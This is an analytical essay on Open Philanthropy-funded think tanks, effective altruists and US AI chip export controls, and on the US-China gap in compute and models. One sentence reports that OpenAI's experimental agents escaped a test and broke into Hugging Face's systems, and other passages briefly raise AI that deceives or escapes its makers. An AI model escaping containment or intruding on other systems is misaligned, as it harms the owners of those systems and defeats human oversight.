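According to government documents obtained for the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny held senior White House posts until June 2022 and brought Buchanan in from CSET to help with AI policy. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it monthly, so Open Philanthropy was not paying for a White House official in this case.

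The news site Semafor called Buchanan one of the key architects of the chip controls. Transformer, citing Wired, says a few people who had overlapped at CSET and in the White House did the main work, and names Matheny, Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra. Saif Khan, a CSET analyst who wrote about chips, joined the National Security Council in April 2021.

The dates are also consistent with this account. The Wire China (2025) reports that Biden's staff spent two years preparing the controls and that the president had approved them by early 2022. Matheny was working in the White House when Biden approved them, though he had left by the time they were released in October.

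Several of these people had already said in public what they wanted. Carrick Flynn had earlier worked at the same Oxford institute as Matheny. In his CSET brief *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he warned of serious risks to national and global security if democracies lost their lead in AI. In September 2020, Matheny urged a House committee to support joint controls with allies on chipmaking equipment. Khan told senators in March 2021 that controls would help democracies lead in advanced chips. In the same testimony, he asked the United States to look for ways to work with China to build confidence and avoid a race to the bottom, so at least one of the main advocates wanted both controls and cooperation from the start.

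The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, reached a similar conclusion in 2021. It wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. The law firm MassPoint PLLC notes that it recommended export controls for this, especially on chipmaking equipment. Matheny was a commissioner, but most of its members had no connection with effective altruism.

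These people formed a small circle. Khan co-wrote *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al., 2021), an Oxford report on the US government's tools for shaping AI. The report thanks Matheny, Toner and Flynn, as well as Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the first CSET grant for Open Philanthropy, and Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing.

The officials' motives overlapped with those of safety researchers more than the public announcement of the controls suggested. According to The Wire China, Biden's staff believed that America's lead in AI was at stake and that national security depended on it. But The Japan Times (2023) reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Council had a second aim, arms control. Without the best chips, China's army might develop AI weapons more slowly, which would give governments time to agree on rules and eventually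 to guard against dangers such as computers that lock out their makers. Safety researchers make much the same case for a lead, but the officials didn't necessarily get it from them, since people who work on arms control have been trying to gain time since the first atomic bombs.

### The charge in Jacobin and the reply

Jacobin argued in February 2024 that the October 2022 export controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. CSET's members and former members had written at length about using export rules to hamper China's progress in AI, and some of them then took White House jobs where they could do so. Most of the evidence had appeared in an earlier piece by the same writer in May 2023, and much of it is solid. People with roots in effective altruism did call for the controls and join the administration that imposed them.

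The argument is weaker where it uses someone's job as evidence of what they did in it. The 2023 article said that advising on the controls would have been part of Matheny's duties, which is probably true but doesn't show that he gave any advice. It ended by saying that if longtermists had not produced the policy directly, they had at least approved of it enthusiastically, but many people approve of policies they had no part in making.

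In a similar argument on the EA Forum in November 2024, one user remembered CSET as trying to calm fears in Washington about Chinese AI. According to this user, CSET's early research under Matheny showed that Chinese AI was less advanced than people in Washington believed, and effective altruists supported the work because they thought false fears were making an arms race more likely.

In 2018, US Air Force general VeraLinn Jamieson said that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems the year before and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, estimated for CSET that the Chinese government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research and development in 2018. They had only low to moderate confidence in that figure,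 but were more confident that the government was not spending tens of billions a year.

The general's figure covered all spending on AI systems, while the CSET analysts' figure covered only public money for research, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. But anyone who had mistaken the larger figure for a government research budget would have been less alarmed after reading the CSET analysis.

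CSET also published findings that hawks would welcome. After a later study of more than 18,300 Chinese military contracts, CSET researchers said that China's army might be spending as much on AI as America's, or even more, according to the South China Morning Post. Publishing both kinds of result makes CSET look more like a research group than a campaign for either side.

The forum user accepted that CSET's work on export controls was harder to describe as calming. Some supporters had liked the controls because they would slow China down without speeding up American AI progress. Another user replied that everything he had written or read about the controls was mainly about beating China in AI.

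The two descriptions of CSET are compatible. If China is behind, Americans have less reason to panic, but they also have a lead worth protecting, and controls are more likely to preserve a lead than to create one. Flynn makes this connection in the brief by warning about democracies losing their lead. Flynn also saw that controls have drawbacks. CSET published the brief with a warning about import substitution, in which a country replaces foreign goods with its own, and about eroding the United States and its allies' advantage in the chip supply chain.

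The documents prove that Open Philanthropy paid for most of CSET, that CSET staff recommended controls on chip technology before 2022, and that some of those staff later helped make the controls in government. They suggest, but don't prove, that the controls depended on these people. The Washington Examiner, which is critical of them, acknowledges that a think tank's donors don't necessarily dictate what its former staff do, because donors often choose people who already agree with them.

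Washington might have restricted the chips anyway. Before Matheny or Buchanan joined the White House, the first Trump administration had put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and added SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in 2020. Those measures targeted particular companies, though, while the 2022 rules restricted the whole country's access to the chips used for advanced AI. That design reflects a belief that compute decides who leads in AI, an idea CSET's analysts had spent years developing. The analysts probably made the controls arrive sooner and fit AI more closely, but Washington already wanted to hold China back.

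The Washington Examiner also raises a possible conflict of interest. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of Open Philanthropy's money. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, and Anthropic has since lobbied for the chip controls. CSET's $55 million grant in January 2019 can't have been intended to help Anthropic, which didn't exist yet, but the suspicion is more reasonable for later grants. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

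Buchanan told the newspaper he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also said he had spent his career working for safe technology and for American rather than Chinese leadership in AI, and he apparently saw no tension between the two goals.

### RAND and the fellows

After leaving the White House, Matheny became president of RAND, a large policy research organisation. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at his discretion, and praised his record at IARPA, CSET and the White House. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October, part of which Matheny put into a new research centre on China. Four more gifts followed, including $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

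| Award date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.92 million |
| January 2022 | Technology policy fellows | $2.87 million |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million |
| April 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million |
| 2024 | RAND | $5 million |
| After July 2024 | RAND | $6 million |
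| 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million |

The gifts to RAND total $32 million, but all of them came after October 2022, so they can't have contributed to the original export controls. They might have affected later ones. Matheny said at an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action due from the White House the next week. The US government tightened the chip rules that same month. But "informed" could mean that RAND supplied the main idea or only that its work was one of many papers officials had, and the head of a think tank has good reason to tell his staff that officials read their work.

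Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work in policy jobs. *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, lists 15 fellows, their hosts and a total cost of $2,869,940. One fellow went to a senator's office, one to a Senate subcommittee, and three to federal departments or agencies, including the Pentagon's policy office. The other ten went to think tanks and nonprofits. Some of the 15 worked on preventing pandemics, and none went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the export rules.

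Lazzaro (2023), summarising a Politico investigation, described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence" through more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The word "covertly" is unfair, because Open Philanthropy invited applications and publishes the fellows' names. But a voter who writes to a senator about AI would probably not know that a foundation with strong views on the subject had arranged a staff member's job.

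The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helped to start with $2.9 million, runs a larger fellowship. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress, six with Democrats, and others in the Defense and Commerce Departments and the White House. Horizon's own profiles of two fellows mention chip controls. One worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, and studied whether they could reduce the risk of someone using AI to create a biological weapon.

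Horizon says it takes no policy positions and that the host office decides what a fellow works on. The newspaper's source close to the institute said the fellows disagree about export controls, and some have published criticism of arguments that AI could end the world. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still sees a conflict of interest when fellows work on policies that matter to their funders. That criticism doesn't depend on the fellows' opinions. Few congressional offices have staff who understand AI chips, so a foundation can change what Congress pays attention to by supplying them.

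The best evidence of money going directly to chip controls is from May 2025, when the Institute for Security and Technology announced an Open Philanthropy-funded project to investigate violations of the chip rules and strengthen their enforcement (IST 2025). Six years earlier, Open Philanthropy had worried that Washington was too interested in superiority, but its money was now helping to preserve an American lead. It could argue that better enforcement slows a dangerous technology without requiring anyone to race, though a Chinese official would see little difference between that and seeking superiority.

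### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that reports to Congress each year, asked Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. This was its top recommendation. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was also racing towards AGI.

The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's report for evidence of this and found nothing substantive. The 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always where it recommended that the United States build it. Lovely also found basic mistakes. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI a model. Its definition of AGI covered both systems as good as people and systems better than the best people at everything, so it was unclear what the programme would try to build.

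Lovely pointed out that China's 2017 AI plan, which hawks often cite for its goal of world leadership by 2030, set targets that looked like ordinary industrial growth. He didn't claim to know that China wasn't racing. One reader objected that a seven-year-old document revealed little about what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, and that mistakes about product names didn't matter much. The reader was right about the plan, but a commission that wants a wartime effort has to show that China is racing, and this one had the time and staff to look for evidence.

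Later Chinese documents have not supported the commission's case. As Transformer notes, Beijing's "AI+" plan doesn't mention AGI, and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. The government also hasn't gathered the country's compute in one place, which a state-run crash programme would need to do. Chinese companies' ambitions may differ from the government's, but the commission was proposing a contest between governments.

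The claim also had a precedent in 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Lovely compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

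The recommendation upset many people on the EA Forum. One user said they had cried all day and thought the community had contributed to it, because important people had read Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which predicted a government AGI project. Another said Aschenbrenner would probably never have written it without the community's ideas and mentors. A third accepted this but denied that it made everyone responsible, since most of the 1930s physicists whose work made the atomic bomb possible did not have a bomb in mind.

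There is little evidence of direct influence on the commission. When another user went through its list of witnesses, CSET was the only organisation with apparent links to effective altruism. It had given two testimonies, and on a quick reading neither clearly encouraged an arms race. CSET had also sent Toner to testify at another of the commission's hearings, and forum users have thanked her for trying to reduce hawkishness towards China. Aschenbrenner's influence is more plausible, because his essays had come out only five months earlier and attracted much attention, but nobody in the discussion showed that the commissioners had relied on them.

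A sceptic of the movement argued that AI safety advocates had spent years telling people that superintelligence was coming soon and would be immensely powerful, so it was predictable that someone would ignore the warnings and decide to build it first. The reply was that the claim seemed to be true, and the alternative was to lie. Many in the movement had also argued against talking publicly about how powerful AI might become. This is a fair defence against the charge of recklessness, but many effective altruists judge actions by their results, and that includes results they didn't want.

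Another criticism, from one user, was that the chip controls were a declaration of hostility and enough to start an arms race by themselves, because they pushed the two economies apart and left each side with less to lose. That goes too far, since governments have restricted military technology for decades without always starting a race. But it is fair to ask people who support the controls and oppose a Manhattan Project to explain where they would stop. Some have done so. Schmidt, whose commission had wanted America two generations ahead in chips, later joined Hendrycks in opposing a crash programme.

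### What allying with hawks gains and costs

A safety advocate with ten minutes to brief a congressional aide can explain that an AI system might one day deceive its makers and escape their control, or she can say that advanced American chips are reaching the Chinese army. The aide may find the first claim strange but will already care about the second. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's top officials had come back to China, so raising China was an obvious way for advocates to get those officials' attention.

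The issue also brings in Republicans, whom a left-leaning movement would otherwise find hard to reach. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, worked with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, on letters raising concerns about Nvidia's relationship with China. He then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign customers in buying the best chips, and senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office at the time, but it is unclear whether the fellow helped to shape the legislation. His staff did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked.

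These incentives may change what people believe as well as what they say. One forum user suspected that policy staff mostly became hawkish after spending time in Washington, where seeming friendly to China is a disadvantage. He thought it was especially hard to argue there both that AI will be enormously powerful and that there is no hurry to beat China to it. Another user remembered arguments about beating China as common among effective altruists before ChatGPT. If so, some policy staff may have kept an older view. A third user had not seen such arguments. Flynn's brief, published in February 2020, shows that at least some people in these circles cared about a democratic lead well before ChatGPT.

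One drawback of the alliance is that opponents of safety rules can also argue that the United States must stay ahead of China. In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, said it showed that Trump was right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI. Safety advocates had wanted both the bill and the order, but they were badly placed to complain because they had made the same argument about China to Washington themselves.

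Politicians can also keep the goal of America winning but change the policy, as Sacks and the rest of the Tech Right did in favouring chip sales abroad. According to Transformer, some of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is close, which leaves much less reason to deny China chips. Safety advocates who had argued that the controls would help America win now had to argue about what winning means.

Talk of an AI race also makes work harder for people in China who work on AI safety. Kwan Yee Ng, who leads work on international governance at Concordia AI in Beijing, says that such talk "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". She thinks China's emphasis on using AI throughout the economy can be explained by its strong industry and smaller supply of advanced chips, without assuming a hidden plan for AGI. The China scholar Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025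 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is racing for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one session said this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

The participant's reaction matters because American opponents of a pause usually assume that China wouldn't join one. If statements from Washington weaken the Chinese officials and scientists who favour caution, those statements help make the assumption true. The size of this effect is unclear, because Beijing has its own reasons for regulating AI and may not care much about American slogans.

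American politicians who want cooperation with China face criticism at home. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI with two Chinese scientists in 2026, conservatives accused him of socialising with Chinese officials. The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded lobby group, said that American lawmakers were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. A safety group that relies on Republican votes for chip controls would have to think carefully before joining such a panel, even if it wanted a treaty.

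### Attacks from the left and from the Trump administration

Jacobin attacked effective altruists for starting a new arms race with China. Seven months later, Republican senator Ted Cruz criticized many of the same people over their domestic policy work. In a letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he demanded that Matheny explain RAND's part in Biden's executive order on AI, and raised the $16 million from Open Philanthropy, Matheny's seat on Horizon's board and his connection with Anthropic. Cruz thought the order would let the government control speech and protect large AI companies from competition, but he did not mention the chip controls.

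A RAND spokesperson said RAND had offered only initial recommendations for parts of the order, while Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial drafts. If Politico was right, RAND's influence on safety rules for American companies is better documented than its influence on the chip controls.

The Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism became much louder in September 2026. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the armed forces, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, called its ideology dangerous. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, explains that the administration fears both losing ground to China and a fall in the stock market,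 which AI companies have driven up. Trump had just rejected an international AI slowdown, after warnings from Altman and Amodei. Attacking an unpopular-sounding philosophy was a way to discredit worries about AI before they became law, and the movement's left-leaning membership made it an easier target.

Years of support for chip controls did not protect the movement from the administration's complaint that it was slowing American companies, and many safety advocates really do disagree with the administration about that. Jacobin had noticed the chip controls, the other half of a common position that would restrict both China's access to chips and what American companies may build. Someone who holds both views will look like a warmonger to people who mainly dislike the controls and like a saboteur to people who mainly dislike the regulation. The position may still be right, but few natural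 allies support all of it.

The attacks did not make Americans less worried. A Politico poll found that 63% believed AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and Forlini reports that hostility to AI had grown since the campaign began. The campaign may not have caused that growth. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its experimental agents had escaped a test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which would have alarmed people whatever the Pentagon posted.

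In October, a conservative student newspaper took the accusation further. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) claimed that effective altruists had planned the public push for a slowdown, including an open letter that 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a week after the disclosure. The article's evidence is mostly about careers and money. One leader of a group that helped with the letter had held an EA Forum account since 2015 and spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016, and another had donated to the same political committee as Anthropic's allies. These links show that the organisers moved in the same circles, which helps explain how they acted so quickly. They don't show that there was a secret plan, just as Matheny's CV doesn't show that he wrote the chip controls.

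## What chip export controls have done and whether they serve safety

Between 2022 and late 2026, Chinese buyers acquired about a seventh as much AI compute as American buyers, and the export controls were a large part of the reason. Yet the best Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones. Chinese labs had smuggled chips, rented them abroad, trained on American models' answers and learned to use compute more efficiently. So the controls have limited China's access to chips much more than they have held back its models, which are what people worry about. Whether the controls make a catastrophe less likely depends on how far the model gap can grow, and on what the United States would do with a bigger lead.

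### How controls could lower or raise the risk

The simplest safety argument for export controls is that they limit how many labs can reach the frontier, since few can do so without a large supply of the best chips. Each lab at the frontier might lose control of a system or release one that helps a terrorist. Chinese labs are a particular worry because many of them publish their models' weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Anthropic cites an outside assessment which found that one such model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, refused requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons far less often than American frontier models did.

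Export controls will probably delay a dangerous Chinese model rather than prevent it, so this argument depends on what people do with the extra months. Firefox's developers, for example, used early access to Claude Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a model with the same abilities had been free to download that month, attackers could have used it to look for the same bugs.

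Controls might also help safety by giving American developers a lead that lets them proceed more cautiously, or by giving the US government something to offer China in exchange for a deal.

But controls could backfire. A ban on selling American chips to China gives Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, a huge home market. If China learns to make enough good chips itself, the United States will lose its power to restrict Chinese compute and much of its ability to measure it. Controls could also raise China's "enmity", a term from Armstrong and colleagues' race model, and so give its developers more reason to cut corners on safety.

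The remaining danger is that having a lead encourages the leader to rush. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by a research firm that specialises in China, describes Anthropic and many hawks as arguing that the United States has a limited window in which to use its compute lead, as AI gets closer to building its own successors. Someone who believes this could want to use the lead for safety work, but could equally want to build as fast as possible before the window closes.

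### From the H20 to rented data centres

The US government has changed its policy on chip export controls several times since the start of 2025. That January, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and the weights of some AI models. In May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), it was unclear for a long time afterward which parts of the rule still applied.

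Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to stay within the Biden-era limits. It is good at inference, which means running a finished model for users, though it is not one of the best chips overall. The Trump administration blocked its sale and then relented. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the reversal to personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who told the president that America was better off if China depended on American-designed chips than if it went without them.

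The same reasoning led Washington to allow sales of the much stronger H200 for a fee. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* calls the policy a hedge, since Washington keeps some influence by controlling access instead of refusing it. Critics feared that American companies would help finance the Chinese AI meant to replace them.

Few of the chips seem to have arrived, at least at first. Beijing discouraged its labs from buying them, and in July a Commerce official still described deliveries as very small. Yet a House committee said in November that the US government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters headline listed by the Council on Foreign Relations. Approval did not guarantee delivery, so Beijing as well as Washington was deciding how many American chips China got.

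Sales to China can also reduce the compute available to American companies. Nvidia cannot meet demand for its chips, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that officials must refuse exports to China that would take supplies from American customers. Suppose the United States has ten units of compute and China has one. If one of the American units went to China instead, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 4.5:1. The actual effect is smaller, because the H200 is older than the chips American companies are waiting to buy.

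In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals away from its two most capable models, citing a possible way round their safeguards against hacking (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone. It was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips, and the government soon reversed the order. The episode should worry safety advocates who support chip controls, because the order would have shut many of Anthropic's own engineers out of its models, and a Chinese lab, Z.ai, released a free model the next day and advertised it as open to users in any country.

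The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 dealt with a much larger gap in the controls. Earlier rules covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent thousands of them in Malaysia. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide large amounts of compute to companies based in China or owned by Chinese parents. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. By Nvidia's specifications, that is about 760 H200s, far fewer than a lab needs to train a frontier model.

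Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between linked data centres, and the rule also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after its chips have arrived. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Although the rule tightened controls on chips, it also formally scrapped most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

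The Bureau of Industry and Security is part of the Commerce Department, but it announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. The Commerce Secretary reportedly had reservations.

Huang's resignation that month had removed the best-known opponent of tighter controls. In *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, MacCarthy (2026) observed that this allowed an older bipartisan consensus to return. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included measures that would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, require companies to track their chips and press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment. Leaders of both parties in the House now seemed ready to accept them. On 23 November the Commerce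 Department also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, and six other firms in the region. MacCarthy, who opposes the controls, rightly noted that the resignation had no bearing on the arguments for or against them.

### How much less compute China has

Anthropic most prominently cites a projection that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This matches the estimate in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which multiplies the number of chips each company is likely to make by the performance of each chip. The analysis deliberately favours Huawei by assuming that it made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and will make two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's output still falls relative to Nvidia's because Nvidia's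 grows faster.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, reached a similar result by looking at memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to feed them data quickly, and Chinese factories make very little of it. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei would get from Chinese factories, and will get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Multiplying the two, Huawei's computing output would be about 1% of Nvidia's.

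Even large-scale memory smuggling would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied, it would have about as much as Nvidia. But it would get only a ninth as much computing from each gigabyte, so its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. With Chinese-made memory alone, its output would be about 1% of Nvidia's. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, or 4%. Foreign memory that Huawei has stockpiled or smuggled presumably accounts for the output above 1%.

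These figures compare two manufacturers, not two countries. China also has Nvidia chips that it bought before the rules tightened or obtained by evading them. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so Epoch AI used customs records to trace where they went next. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the compute, because so many of its chips are weak.

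| What is compared | American advantage |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's output and Huawei's, 2026 | about 25 times |
| The same, if Huawei uses only Chinese-made memory, through 2028 | about 100 times |
| AI compute acquired by each country since 2022 | about 7 times |
| Compute in the US and all compute available to Chinese firms, before tighter enforcement | about 6 times |
| Best public models, general benchmarks | about 3 months |
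| Best public models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The advantage shrinks at nearly every step from making chips to using them. People who say the controls have crippled China tend to cite the figures on chipmaking at the top of the table, while those who say the controls have failed tend to cite the figures on chip use at the bottom.

### Why Chinese models are only months behind

The best downloadable models, which are Chinese, trail the best public American ones by three months on general benchmarks, according to Raschka, and by six to seven months on cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, see an even smaller gap, rating the rich democracies as dominant in chips and cloud computing but only level with China in AI models.

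A sevenfold gap in compute can't be compared directly with a three-month gap in models, because one is a ratio and the other is a length of time. Aschenbrenner's estimate of roughly tenfold progress a year allows a rough conversion. At that rate, a lab with the same methods and a seventh of the compute would be about 10 months behind. If only compute were improving, at threefold a year, it would be about 21 months behind.

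Chinese labs' shortage of chips should put them roughly 10 to 21 months behind, but on general benchmarks they are three months behind. By the same conversion, a three-month lag corresponds to less than a twofold disadvantage, and a lag of six or seven months to a three- or fourfold one. These are crude estimates based on rates from 2024, but they suggest that Chinese labs have made up for most of what they lack in chips.

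Official figures don't include all the chips that Chinese AI companies have. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips that cannot legally be sold to China.

Renting chips was easier, and until November the controls did not cover it. According to the Financial Times, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. Customs records would count those chips under the country that hosts the data centre, so the 10% figure probably understates what Chinese companies can use. They would rent abroad because computing capacity in China is limited. According to Cottier's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*,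 Huawei's big AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

Distillation also saves compute because a lab that trains on an American model's answers gets much of the benefit of the American company's experiments without repeating the ones that failed. In April 2026 the State Department told its diplomats to raise the practice with foreign governments, according to a cable reported in The East is Read's *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*. A lab can use distillation to catch up with an existing model, but would struggle to use it to get ahead.

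Chinese engineers have also become very efficient. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts don't think this fully explains their efficiency. Searching for better algorithms takes compute, as Anthropic says, but scarcity also gives engineers a strong reason to look for savings, and they keep any they find.

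Nobody has worked out how much each of these contributes, and the case for enforcement depends on the answer. If rented chips and distillation explain most of the missing months, closing those routes should push Chinese models much further behind. If efficiency explains most of them, tighter enforcement will widen the gap in chips but have little effect on the gap in models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) takes roughly the pessimistic view, arguing that controls on hardware alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI. The November rule should be a decent test, because if it works, Chinese labs ought to be visibly falling further behind by late 2027.

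The larger lag in cybersecurity hints that the benchmarks overstate what Chinese models can do, since it is easier to train a model for a well-known test than to make it good at breaking into computers. If so, the controls have done more for safety than the three-month figure suggests, because hacking is one of the abilities that people most want to keep from those who would misuse it.

### Two paths to 2030

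Rhodium Group compared two policies that President Trump might follow. Under the transactional policy, he lets Chinese companies rent American compute only through the big American cloud providers. Under the other, the government withdraws the H200 licences and enforces the rules on renting and smuggling. The figures are ratios of the compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese firms.

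| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China struggles to make chips | 2030, if China makes many more chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Robust enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Enforcement doubles the gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12. A study cited by Anthropic similarly estimated an elevenfold advantage if Washington tightened its restrictions. On the same rough conversion as before, a twelvefold gap would put Chinese labs 13 to 27 months behind, close to the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for. But by the same conversion, they should already be at least 10 months behind today. Doubling the gap adds only about four to eight months, before Chinese engineers find new ways to make up the difference.

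How much export policy matters by 2030 depends heavily on Huawei. If China struggles to make chips, the choice of policy determines whether the US has 17 times China's computing power or 5 times. If China succeeds, the choice is between 5 times and 3 times, a difference worth perhaps three to six months.

Rhodium Group treats China's success at making chips as independent of American policy, but opponents of the controls think the two are linked. If they are right and strict enforcement is what makes China's struggling chip industry succeed, both strict enforcement and the transactional policy lead to a fivefold gap in 2030. Hawks would have gained a bigger lead before 2030 but no lasting advantage. Someone who expects the most dangerous systems to arrive in 2027 or 2028 might gladly accept that, but someone who expects them in the mid-2030s should not.

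Rhodium Group expects that fear of Chinese retaliation and the shifting influence of Trump's advisers will keep Washington from committing to either policy.

### Self-reliance and hostility

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls have already backfired. They write that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening controls, perhaps because the restrictions forced China to build its own cheap, open AI. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, Chinese models accounted for under 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

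Nobody knows what would have happened without the controls. With plenty of legal chips, Chinese labs might have closed the gap completely. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around on price, so the use of Chinese models there is stronger evidence that they are popular and cheap than that they are as good. Their popularity still matters for safety, because any weaknesses in their safeguards spread to the companies that use them. Lohn (2026), testifying to the US-China commission, said that even major American companies use Chinese models, because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to an AI company.

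MacCarthy makes the self-reliance argument more carefully. He thinks Chinese leaders don't want American chips in their systems at all, because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. They would rather use Huawei's weaker chips for a while than depend on America permanently, so in his view the controls only help China become self-sufficient.

Beijing's coolness towards the H200 supports MacCarthy's reading of Chinese motives but weakens his conclusion. If China turns away better chips when it is allowed to buy them, it doesn't need an American ban to push it towards Huawei. It was also trying to build a chip industry long before the October 2022 controls. Anthropic points out that the Made in China 2025 strategy and the national chip investment fund both started years earlier. MacCarthy could answer that the controls convinced Beijing that the danger of being cut off was real, and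 that selling chips again doesn't change that belief, but this seems hard to test.

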